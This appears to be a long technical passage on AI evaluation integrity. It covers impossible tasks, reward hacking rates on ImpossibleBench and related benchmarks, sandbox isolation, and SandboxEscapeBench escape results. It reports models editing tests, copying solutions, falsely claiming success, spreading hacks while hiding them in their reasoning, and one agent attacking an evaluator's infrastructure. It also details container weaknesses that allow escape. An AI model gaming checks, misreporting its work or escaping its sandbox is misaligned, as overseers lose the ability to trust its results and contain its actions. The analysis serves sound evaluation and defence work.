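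A model's pass is good evidence of solvability only if the model solved the task itself. A copied solution adds no evidence beyond what the reference solution already provides. During the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, one frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks.

### Unsolved is not impossible

When Marchand and colleagues first ran SandboxEscapeBench, no model solved any task at the top two levels of difficulty, although the reference scripts had already shown that the tasks were possible. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the benchmark. The later runs used newer models and a budget of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the gain.

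*ProgramBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild existing software from scratch, is a similar case. In May 2026 the listed Claude models fully solved none of its 200 tasks, although the original programs show that solutions exist. When the agents had internet access, judge models flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. The prompt forbade this, but it was easier than rebuilding the programs.

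Evaluators therefore can't tell from failures alone whether a task is impossible, and this includes the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. To show that a task is impossible, they have to find the reason. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, for example, the container lacked a piece of security software that a test needed. The testing program skipped the test and the grader counted the skip as a failure, so no patch could have passed.

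### Why an impossible task reverses the comparison

For an ordinary task, evaluators hope that the intended route takes less effort than any shortcut. Better models and bigger budgets help by making the intended route achievable. For an impossible task, no model can succeed by the intended route at any budget, so any exploit that works is easier. Hardening the environment can make exploits more difficult, but unless it closes every route, an exploit remains the only way to pass.

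In the previous section's formula, an impossible task has $a=0$, so every pass is undeserved and the expected score is $ru$, the share of tasks with an open route times the probability that the agent takes it. If 5 tasks in a set of 100 are impossible, an honest agent can score at most 95, and an agent that scores 97 must have cheated on at least two tasks. The ranking then wrongly favors the cheating agent, because the honest agent loses points for faults in the test. Even a few impossible tasks can ruin a measurement of high reliability. METR points out in its note that if broken tasks cap every model's score at 98%, the estimated 99% time horizon of every model is zero.

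The agent can stop and report that the task is broken instead of using the exploit, so its behaviour depends on whether it treats an honest failure as acceptable.

### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this with coding tasks made impossible on purpose. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and from SWE-bench, and a model altered their tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, and in the "conflicting" version, an extra test demands a different result from an existing one. The agent can read and edit the tests and gets up to ten submissions. It is told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed, so it can pass only by breaking these instructions.

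The models tested are now old, but their cheating rates were high. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 passed 49%. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test case and handled it differently. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of one-off tasks.

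Instructions made a large difference on the short problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting tasks when the prompt told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but on only 1% with the strict prompt. The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%. Letting agents end the run by asking for human help had a larger effect there, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but somewhat lowered performance on the original tasks.

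These rates may be somewhat too low. Zhong and colleagues checked that the original solution and an empty patch both failed each altered SWE-bench task, but both would also fail if the test file didn't run. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file, so even code written to satisfy the bad test couldn't have passed.

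Newer models differ widely. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the specification. Each model did 120 runs in September and October 2026:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% |
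| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% |

The two Claude models reported the bad test in 238 of their 240 runs. The prompt told agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but it also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. This made it more like ImpossibleBench's loose prompt than its strict one. Ozer and Nti then added guidance that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. With this guidance, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs.

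Kimi K3 often seems to have been only making the best of contradictory orders, since it clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs. That doesn't excuse Gemini 3.6 Flash, which recognised the conflict every time and never clearly explained it to the user. The motive makes no difference to a score, but an evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves when honest work fails should make sure that the instructions permit failure.

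*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) counts successful hacks in 42 of 103 transcripts from Qwen3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, on ImpossibleBench's short problems. The newest models may do better. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that those from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

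Failure during a run also seems to increase cheating. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on ImpossibleBench's conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. *Breaking Bad* (2026) traces activity inside three models and finds that a pattern associated with a task going badly builds up before the hack. But a hopeless task doesn't always produce more cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its judges classified 57.1% of submissions as reward hacking overall, but only 16.3% on a task whose data contained nothing to learn. Part of that gap comes from the judging rule, which excused agents that read the test answers but didn't exploit them in their final submission.

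### AISI's misconfigured task

In these coding experiments, the easiest exploit was to change a few lines of code, which did no harm outside the test. But in the cybersecurity task that AISI had misconfigured, the agent had no legitimate way to reach the flag. It kept trying to cheat and eventually attacked AISI's own evaluation infrastructure from an outside service.

AISI reports no damage and no leaked information, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. It has since strengthened its systems. The case doesn't prove that the impossible task caused the attack, because every model in AISI's analysis also tried to cheat in some runs, including on tasks that worked. It does show how far an agent may go when it can't solve a task as intended and still has budget left. Attacking the evaluator's own systems would take far more effort than solving an ordinary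 practice task as intended, but this task had no intended solution that worked.

Running a reference solution in the same configuration would probably have exposed the fault before the agent started. Evaluators should rerun the solution whenever they change the environment, since a change to the network or the container can make a solvable task impossible.

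## Estimating how hard the sandbox is to leave

The skill and effort needed to leave a sandbox depend on what separates the agent from its host computer and from other computers. Evaluators mostly create that separation with containers, virtual machines and network allowlists. The agent that attacked AISI's infrastructure did so through an outside internet service, so its sandbox must have let it reach the internet.

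### What each barrier separates

A *container* is a group of programs that the operating system isolates from everything else on the same computer, giving them their own view of the files, the network and other running programs. But a container uses the *kernel* (the core of the operating system) of its *host*, the computer it runs on. That kernel handles the programs' requests for files, memory and network connections, and it also enforces the container's limits. An agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel to take control of it therefore escapes those limits and controls the host and any other containers on it.

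A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor creates it and gives it a share of the real hardware. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs government research centres, explains that kernels typically have more places where an attacker can try to break in than hypervisors do. Security engineers therefore generally consider containers the weaker barrier.

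Virtual machines use more computing power, so some evaluators compromise by using gVisor, software that handles a container's requests in a separate kernel so that the container never touches the host's kernel directly. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, supports gVisor. Marchand and colleagues observe that large AI providers typically use gVisor or small virtual machines, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers made with Docker, the most common container software.

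A *network allowlist* lists the destinations a sandbox may contact and blocks all others. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how this works in Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations. By default, a sandbox in Hawk can reach only the other containers in the same run and a service that looks up network names. Some of Hawk's settings would still let an agent misuse an allowed destination, for instance by uploading data to a package index. Others permit little more than downloads, but METR warns that even a download request can carry some data out.

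| Barrier | What it separates | What the agent can still attack |
|---|---|---|
| Container | the agent's programs and files from the host's | the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | the agent's whole operating system from the host's | the hypervisor |
| Network allowlist | the sandbox from other computers | every destination on the list |

Marchand and colleagues summarise advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on choosing between these barriers. The NCSC cautions that ordinary containers, which rely on the shared kernel for separation, are generally not a strong security boundary on their own. It recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the work doesn't need.

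### Isolation settings in Inspect and Hawk

AISI lets evaluators choose the barrier for each evaluation. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) presents three plug-ins for Inspect. One runs Docker containers and suits simple set-ups, another uses Kubernetes for larger ones, and the third uses Proxmox, which runs virtual machines, for high-risk evaluations. A guide that comes with the toolkit breaks isolation into three separate decisions:

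- Tooling: which tools the model may use, and whether it may run code at all.
- Host: how strongly the sandbox protects the computer underneath.
- Network: which outside systems the agent can reach.

An evaluator can be strict about one of these and relaxed about another. For example, an agent in a virtual machine with open internet access would struggle to reach the host but could look up answers or attack a stranger's server without leaving the machine.

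When AISI released the toolkit in August 2025, it was mainly concerned that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure, and it described misaligned models attacking their own sandboxes as a future problem. AISI now tells Inspect's users not to rely on restricting the agent to an ordinary user account, because a capable model may gain administrator rights inside its container.

An evaluator can't judge how strong a particular sandbox is from the name of its framework, because small changes to the settings can remove a barrier. When Inspect writes the settings for a Docker container itself, it cuts off the container's network access. If an evaluator supplies a settings file, perhaps only to give the agent more memory, that file replaces Inspect's version entirely, and Docker's default applies, which allows outbound internet access. Similarly, at Hawk's standard isolation level, the container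 it creates by default uses gVisor, but a container that the task's author defines runs directly on the host's kernel unless someone chooses otherwise.

Neither framework catches every mistake. Inspect checks that Docker has the features it needs but not that security updates are installed. It blocks settings that let a container write to the host's folders, but it doesn't check for others that expose the host, such as running a container with full privileges. Hawk doesn't test a sandbox for escapes before a run, so METR advises evaluators to inspect the final network settings when isolation matters.

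### A sandbox inside a sandbox

SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI released in March 2026, is the main public measurement of how well agents exploit such mistakes. Each of its 18 tasks places the agent in a container with one deliberate weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, and the flag is a file in the virtual machine but outside the container. Inspect runs outside both. An agent that escapes the container can read the flag, but it is still inside the virtual machine and can't harm the evaluator's systems.

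Four tasks have weaknesses in orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight have weaknesses in the software that runs a container or in the privileges the container receives, and six involve the kernel. All the weaknesses are publicly documented. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026), AISI keeps a second set of tasks private for security and to protect the integrity of its own evaluations.

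The agent has a command line and an internet connection but no search tool. Its instructions tell it that it is in a container, that it should escape, and where to find the flag, but not which weakness is present. They also tell it that it is working for an ethical security company and may do anything necessary to succeed.

The difficulty levels from 1 to 5 come from the expert ratings of solving time described in the previous section. The three experts' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each pair of experts gave the same rating on only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, but never differed by more than two levels. The levels are a reasonable guide to how difficult experts expect an escape to be, though the estimated times for levels 3 and 4 overlap.

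### Results by level

The table gives success rates for four models, from five runs per task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the nine models in the original study, had the original budget of 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, two of the four newer models, had the later budget of 100 million.

| Level | Tasks | Expert's estimated time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
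|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% | 40% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 0% | 47% | 87% |

(The main text reports no successes at level 5 for Opus 4.5, but the detailed results credit it with two in five runs on one task. Opus 4.5 also found an unintended way out of that task during development, so the researchers may have discounted those two runs.)

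The level 1 weaknesses are a container with full privileges, a container that can write to the host's settings, and a container that can send commands to Docker. These are ordinary configuration mistakes, and AISI says they can easily arise in developers' tools and hastily built test harnesses. Even GPT-5 mini, a much smaller model, escaped in 93% of its level 1 runs. If a sandbox contains one of these mistakes, its environment hardness is close to zero for any recent frontier model.

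The 40% average at level 3 combines tasks with very different results. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 14 of 15 runs on the same three tasks and never on the other four. Two of the three involved privileges that the container shouldn't have had, and the third involved a known kernel flaw. An evaluator whose sandbox had one of those three weaknesses would have been wrong to expect it to hold 60% of the time. Knowing which weaknesses a sandbox might have is therefore more useful than knowing a model's average score.

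The newer models did better at level 5 than at level 4. This reversal may be specific to the level 4 tasks, since there are only two and both involve orchestration.

Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and succeeded in 84% of its runs overall. All 14 of its failed runs, seven of them at level 4, ended because it crashed the sandbox while trying to exploit it. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and end the agent's access. That makes sense if someone is watching the deployment, but a harness that automatically restarts crashed runs would give the agent another try. At the level 4 success rate of 30% per run, an agent with five independent tries has an 83% chance of escaping at least once.

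Some failures also had little to do with ability. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its runs, against about half for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training might have weakened its skills as an agent, but reluctance is another possible explanation. In their transcripts, GPT-5.2 stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and used language resembling a refusal in about 46% of all its runs. Opus 4.5, by contrast, kept trying until it ran out of tokens. A low escape rate can therefore come from a model's reluctance to hack, and an evaluator who treats it as evidence of a strong sandbox may find that the next model escapes more often.

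The transcripts also support using a secret string to grade escapes, because DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 incorrect flags per run.

### What an escape costs

Many of the original runs cost about $1. Since GPT-5 nearly always succeeded on the three level 3 tasks it could solve, an escape on those tasks probably cost no more than a few dollars. The same work would take an expert between half an hour and two hours. Most successful runs had fewer than 25 messages in the transcript.

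The roughly constant gain from each doubling of the budget shows how much a longer run could matter. If that gain is $b$ percentage points and $s_0$ is the success rate at a budget of $B_0$ tokens, the rate at a budget of $B$ is

$$s(B) \approx s_0 + b\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}.$$

Going from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens takes about 5.3 doublings. If each doubling added, say, four points, the larger budget would add about 21 points. A sandbox that looks adequate in a short trial could therefore fail in a long evaluation with the same model.

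The formula describes an average over many different weaknesses and is a poor guide to any one of them. On some tasks, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that an escape takes a minimum amount of work and that runs below that amount will keep failing. On others, successes came at widely varying budgets, so many short tries might work as well as one long one. Marchand and colleagues warn that a weakness may still be exploitable even if no model has exploited it at a given budget. The newer models' results on the harder tasks levelled off as budgets grew, largely because the sandboxes crashed, so this doesn't show that extra tokens had stopped helping.

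To test how much of the effort goes into finding a weakness, the researchers also repeated the tasks with a hint that told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness was present. At budgets below 100,000 tokens, both models did much better with the hint. At larger budgets, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks but helped GPT-5 little. An agent that can read a description of its sandbox, in a public repository or a stray settings file, may therefore need far less effort to leave it.

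### Four ways out that nobody planned

While AISI was building the benchmark, models found four unintended routes to the flag. Two used default login credentials left in the virtual machine around the container. The other two used a known kernel flaw other than the one the task was meant to test. AISI closed these routes by changing the login settings, removing an unneeded kernel feature and taking away a privilege.

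These designers were specialists working only on escapes. Theydeliberately chose each weakness and wrote a script to exploit it, but still missed other ways out of their own containers. A team building a biology or programming evaluation will usually have less security expertise and less time to look, so it should expect to miss some too. Anthropic says many of its most surprising security failures have occurred in sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls, even though its engineers have put more effort into these than into any other way of limiting the damage its agent products can do.

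In one of the two kernel cases, the agent escaped by a much simpler route than the intended one. This would have made the intended flaw look easier to exploit than it was, but the result still correctly showed that the agent could leave the container. Evaluators who want to know how well their own sandbox holds should count every escape, whichever weakness the agent used.

The login credentials show how an agent can avoid a barrier without breaking it. The agent reached the surrounding virtual machine over the network and logged in, so the strength of the container didn't matter. Suppose breaking out of a container takes effort $c$, breaking out of the virtual machine around it takes a further $v$, and reaching the outside through the network takes $n$. Then the effort needed to get out is

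$$\min(c+v,\;n).$$

Adding a virtual machine increases $c+v$. But if a forgotten password or a misconfigured service already makes $n$ smaller than $c$, the extra layer doesn't make the sandbox any harder for this agent to leave.

### From the benchmark to a real sandbox

SandboxEscapeBench can't give evaluators a value for any of these quantities in their own environment. Its scores apply only when a weakness is present. A container with careful settings and current security updates should have none of the benchmark's 18 weaknesses, so an agent would need to find a different mistake or an unknown flaw. The agents were also told to escape and had nobody watching them, so their success rates don't predict how often an agent with an ordinary task would try.

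Other features of the benchmark could make real sandboxes look safer than they are. It includes only known weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how well models find new ones. Marchand and colleagues mention CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which agents found 34 previously unknown flaws. The agents in SandboxEscapeBench also ran in a simple loop, without the web search, planning tools or long-term memory that might have helped them.

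The benchmark also leaves out much of what surrounds the container. It doesn't test escapes through the hypervisor, so it provides no evidence about $v$, the strength of the barrier that the NCSC regards as the minimum. It doesn't test escapes through services that many runs share outside the sandbox, either. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents got out through one of these, a service for installing software packages. AISI's *SandboxBench* covers a little more, with eight challenges in which the agent must escape a container, three in which it must get data past a network filter, and four in which it must find planted credentials.

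For these reasons, even a zero or perfect score on SandboxEscapeBench doesn't establish whether a model can escape a particular sandbox. The benchmark is better evidence about models than about environments, because it shows which known mistakes a given model can exploit and roughly what that costs.

An evaluator can estimate how hard a particular sandbox is to leave by borrowing the benchmark's design. They build a copy of the sandbox inside a separate virtual machine, with the same settings and isolated copies of the services it normally uses, and put a flag outside the sandbox. They then tell a strong model to retrieve the flag, using the largest budget that the real evaluation allows. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) similarly advises evaluators to list an agent's tools, credentials and network paths and to test those paths before a run. Such a test could have revealed that a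 set-up Anthropic used had live internet access, although the prompt described it as offline.

A few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that a sandbox is hard to leave. If a model fails in all five runs, the method that Marchand and colleagues use gives a 95% upper limit of 43% on its true success rate. After 300 independent runs without an escape, the limit would be about 1%. That many runs might cost a few hundred dollars at the benchmark's original budget and prices, but far more at 100 million tokens per run. The limit also applies only to the model and settings tested, and only if the model was trying to get out.

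## Comparing the two on one scale

No published standard appears to compare how hard an environment is to break with how hard its task is to solve. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) rates test environments as strong, moderate or weak on properties such as containment and observability, but these ratings describe only the environment. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on security benchmarks, comes closest to a rule. It proposes giving an agent a fixed budget, such as 10,000 dollars, to attack the environment. If the attack fails, and agents can complete the tasks for less than that sum, the scores are more likely to reflect ability. The paper describes cost as a coarse proxy for security, not a guarantee. The calculations below apply the same idea to public measurements, but they are not an established method.

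### Two budgets for one model

A fair comparison keeps the model and harness fixed and uses one unit, such as tokens or dollars. Let $T$ be the budget at which the model passes by the intended route in half of its runs. Let $E$ be the budget at which it passes by any unintended route in half of its runs, when the evaluator has told it to try to pass that way. If $E$ is smaller than $T$, breaking the test is easier for that model than doing the task.

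$E$ has to cover all the unintended routes together. Suppose an environment has three independent routes, and an agent finds each of them in 21% of runs, however long it looks. An evaluator who tested the routes one at a time would never see the agent find any of them in half of its runs. But an agent that looks for all three finds at least one in $1-0.79^3$, or 51%, of its runs.

Some models never reach half within a budget that the evaluator can afford. The evaluator can then extrapolate, if success rises by a roughly constant amount $b$ with each doubling of the budget, as AISI found for sandbox escapes. A model with success rate $s_0$ at budget $B_0$ would reach half at

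$$B_{50}=B_0\,2^{(0.5-s_0)/b}.$$

This relies on an average trend, so it can be far off for a single task.

For example, a sandbox might have a weakness that SandboxEscapeBench's experts rated at under 30 minutes, while the programming task takes an expert eight hours. Measured in expert time, the task is at least 16 times as hard as the escape. Claude Opus 4.5 has public results on both kinds of task. It escaped in every run on weaknesses with that rating, using at most 2.5 million tokens, so a smaller budget would be enough for it to escape in half its runs. Marchand and colleagues report that many of their runs cost about one dollar each.

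METR estimated the same model's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. With the illustrative slope of $\beta=1$ from earlier, METR's curve gives the model about a 32% chance on an eight-hour task at METR's budget. If each doubling of the budget added four percentage points, the model would need more than four doublings, or about 20 times that budget, to reach 50%.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon is very uncertain, and at the top of its confidence interval the model would already pass more than half of day-long tasks. Even then, escaping would probably cost less than solving the task. Thaman's runs stop after 15 minutes and cost 5 to 50 dollars each on frontier models, so it would be surprising if a day-long task cost as little as a one-dollar escape.

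An agent can escape the sandbox without passing the test. In SandboxEscapeBench, the agent is told to escape and where to find the flag. An agent in an ordinary evaluation would have to notice the weakness while doing something else, get out, and then find an answer or reach the grader. If the answers are on the host computer, finding them adds little work. If the answers and the grader are on a different machine, the escape may not raise the score. $E$ should therefore measure the whole route to a pass. An evaluator worried about damage outside the test needs a separate figure for the escape alone.

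### The budget left after a failure

Even if $E$ is larger than $T$, the environment may not be hard enough, because an agent that fails at the task can spend the rest of its budget on something else. Suppose $T$ is 1 million tokens, $E$ is 5 million, and the evaluation allows 10 million. Half of the runs solve the task within the first million tokens, and the others are stuck for good. If the stuck agents turn to unintended routes, and each further token gives them the same chance of success, the share that get through with their remaining 9 million tokens is

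$$1-2^{-9/5}\approx 71\%.$$

The evaluation then reports a success rate of 86% for a model that can do the task half the time.

To keep that share below 1%, $E$ would have to be about 620 million tokens, or 620 times $T$. The evaluator could instead lower the limit to 2 million tokens, which would reduce the share to 13% but would also cut off honest agents that needed more time. What matters, then, is how $E$ compares with the whole budget, and the margin has to be wide. (On an impossible task, $T$ is infinite and the whole budget is available for unintended routes.)

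The constant chance per token is a simplification. Some escapes seem to need a minimum amount of work, so an agent with few tokens left would be harmless in those cases. But a stuck agent may have learned a lot about the environment from its failed attempts, and its remaining tokens would then be more effective than its first ones.

Models differ in whether they use up their remaining tokens. In their failed runs on SandboxEscapeBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 always kept going until they ran out of tokens, while GPT-OSS-120B stopped early in 80% of its failures and GPT-5 mini in 67%. These agents were told to escape, so the figures show persistence at an assigned goal, not whether an agent with a different task would try to escape.

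Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at runs in which nobody had asked for hacking. In the 51 runs where they could identify the first visible sign of hacking, it appeared a median of 71% of the way through, and in 30 of them it came in the final third. This timing is what we would expect if agents try the honest route first. But the annotators linked 27 of the cases to something the agent had come across, such as exposed test labels, so some agents may have taken that long to find the shortcut.

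A large budget can also bring out behaviour that a short trial would miss. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite a case from BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure information online. Agents that had processed about 30 million tokens began to recognise that they were taking a test, and searched for the benchmark's specification.

### Ten thousand runs and one discovery

Large evaluations run an agent thousands of times, and that changes how rare a route has to be. If one run in 1,000 finds an unintended route, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent runs finds it is

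$$1-0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 99.995\%.$$

Even odds take only 693 runs.

The expected number of discoveries is ten, and ten undeserved passes in 10,000 runs raise the average score by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which may hardly matter. But a single successful boundary breach may be enough to cause real damage.

The 10,000-dollar test also looks weaker at this scale, because an evaluation with 10,000 runs at one dollar each costs as much as the attack did. If many of the agents get stuck and start looking for a way out, together they may put about as much effort into breaking the environment as the attacker did in the test meant to certify it. The attack budget therefore has to exceed the cost of the whole evaluation, not just of one run.

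Testing can't easily rule out routes this rare. To keep the chance of a discovery in 10,000 runs below 1%, the chance per run has to be at most about one in a million. To be 95% confident of that, an evaluator would need about three million test runs without a success. Repeated runs of one model on one task probably tend to begin in similar ways, so they may explore less than the formula assumes, but an evaluator can't count on that.

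A rare discovery does much more harm when agents can share it. Suppose the 10,000 runs happen one after another, and each agent can read what earlier ones found. On average, the first discovery comes after about 1,000 runs, leaving about 9,000 that could use it. The number of possible undeserved passes rises from ten to about 9,000, although no agent has become better at finding the route itself.

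This requires a route that works on many tasks and a way to pass it on. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to building benchmarks, warns that a weakness may be in a single task or in the harness, and that a weakness in the harness affects every task built on it. OpenAI's agents could pass discoveries on through the message board that Houlamy and colleagues describe. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how reward hacking spreads when coding agents interact. In its experiments, agents submitted code that contained a hack, while their reasoning either omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate. An evaluator who reads only the reasoning could miss a hack as it spreads.

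An agent can also carry a discovery from one task to the next. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games, including a file with the answer, and used software to record whenever an agent used one. In one experiment, three models played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and remembered the earlier ones. They often played several games before first using the shortcut, but after that they almost always used it again. Resetting the agent's memory between tasks would prevent this carryover, as long as the agent can't leave notes in files that survive the reset.

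### Whether relative cost predicts behaviour

If agents respond to how much effort cheating takes relative to solving the task, they should cheat more when the task gets harder, even if the shortcuts stay the same. The harder variants in Thaman's benchmark test this directly, because they have more data, more decoys, more hidden checks and tighter limits, but the same shortcuts. The median honest run took 23 tool calls in these variants, up from 12, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The table shows seven of them.

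| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the models at the top of the table are too small to be significant individually, but thirteen increases out of thirteen would be very unlikely by chance. The variants don't isolate effort perfectly, because tighter limits also make honest success less likely, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to find a shortcut.

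Thaman also links tasks into chains of up to seven steps, in which each step needs the output of earlier ones. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. In every family of tasks, the agent can check its own work until the fifth step, which is the first that the grader checks against data or conditions hidden from the agent. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive once an agent can no longer confirm that its honest work is right. If each extra step only added another opportunity to cheat, the rate should climb steadily. But the jump rests on few cases. Each model ran five chains of each length, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five is about five chains out of 65.

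Roth and colleagues varied both how hard the task was to solve and how hard it was to hack. To make the task harder, they reduced the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. An answer file and a bug in the game's code were available throughout. Five models played each game ten times at each of five difficulty levels, and for most models and games the rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty. In one two-guess game of Wordle, the model read the game's code, noticed that the game completed short guesses with letters from the secret word, and decided to use the bug.

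They then kept the task the same and made the shortcut harder. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt told the agent where the answer file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many folders. The rate of hacking fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the file when the prompt gave its location and never read it otherwise. Reading a file that the prompt points to barely counts as hacking, so the decline across the other levels is better evidence.

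These games also favour the shortcut because, under the prompt's rules, looking through files does not use up a turn, while every honest guess does. In a real evaluation, both routes usually draw on the same budget of tokens or time, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

*BAITBENCH* similarly finds that hacking became less common on its machine-learning tasks when larger datasets made the honest route easier. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compares eight models on 20 coding tasks and finds that more models tended to attempt cheating on tasks at the edge of the models' ability.

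*Countdown-Code* (2026), however, found that models that had learned to hack in training did so less often on LeetCode problems than on HumanEval, an easier set of programming exercises. The paper attributes this to the harder problems also making the hacks harder to carry out. That fits the idea that models cheat when cheating is easier than solving the task, but it means an evaluator can't predict the amount of cheating from a task's difficulty alone. Extra difficulty encourages cheating when it adds more effort to the honest work than to the shortcut.

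### What cost leaves out

Relative difficulty explains much less of the difference between models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. On Thaman's tasks, V3 exploited the environment in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and R1-Zero's rate was far higher in all four families of tasks. The two completed similar shares of the tasks, so honest work probably wasn't much harder for R1-Zero. The comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap, because all of their later training differed.

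Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had the two highest success rates in Thaman's comparison, less than a percentage point apart. However, Opus 4.5 never exploited the standard tasks, while o3 did so in 11.8% of cases.

In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, attempts to cheat showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including training meant to make it behave as intended, have a substantial influence. That is plausible, but relative difficulty may also help explain the lack of a trend. A model that is better at hacking finds both the intended and unintended routes easier, so the ratio of $E$ to $T$ may stay about the same from one model to the next.

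Huang and colleagues gave 17 models one attempt at each of 38 research tasks, neither telling them to hack nor forbidding it. The models reward hacked in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended tasks, where the agent designs an experiment, runs it and reports the result, compared with 2.9% of attempts at tasks that required a specific piece of working software. Task structure explained much more of the variation than the choice of model, and a general capability index had almost no correlation with how often a model hacked.

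The gap may be partly due to how little effort cheating takes. An agent that writes its own evaluation needs only a few lines to report a good result, while it is hard to pass off broken software as working. In a task that asked for a certified model, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. But these tasks also leave more room for judgement, and an agent may not treat a convenient choice of method as cheating. The 30.5% could reflect easy shortcuts, unclear rules, or both.

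### Able, inclined and expecting success

An agent gets an undeserved pass when it can pass by an unintended route, is inclined to take that route, and expects it to work. An exploit rate combines these three conditions. In CAISI's runs, for example, o4-mini edited SWE-bench's test files, although the harness restored them before grading. The model was inclined to take this route and apparently expected the edit to count, but it couldn't pass that way.

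An evaluator can measure an agent's ability to game the scoring by giving it permission to do so. Huang and colleagues did this on 16 tasks with passing thresholds above the best honest results they had obtained. The 15 models they tested produced confirmed hacks in 505 of 677 attempts, or 74.6%. Rates without permission were far lower, but the tasks were partly different, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure restraint. Permission is the right condition for estimating $E$ because the next model may be less restrained.

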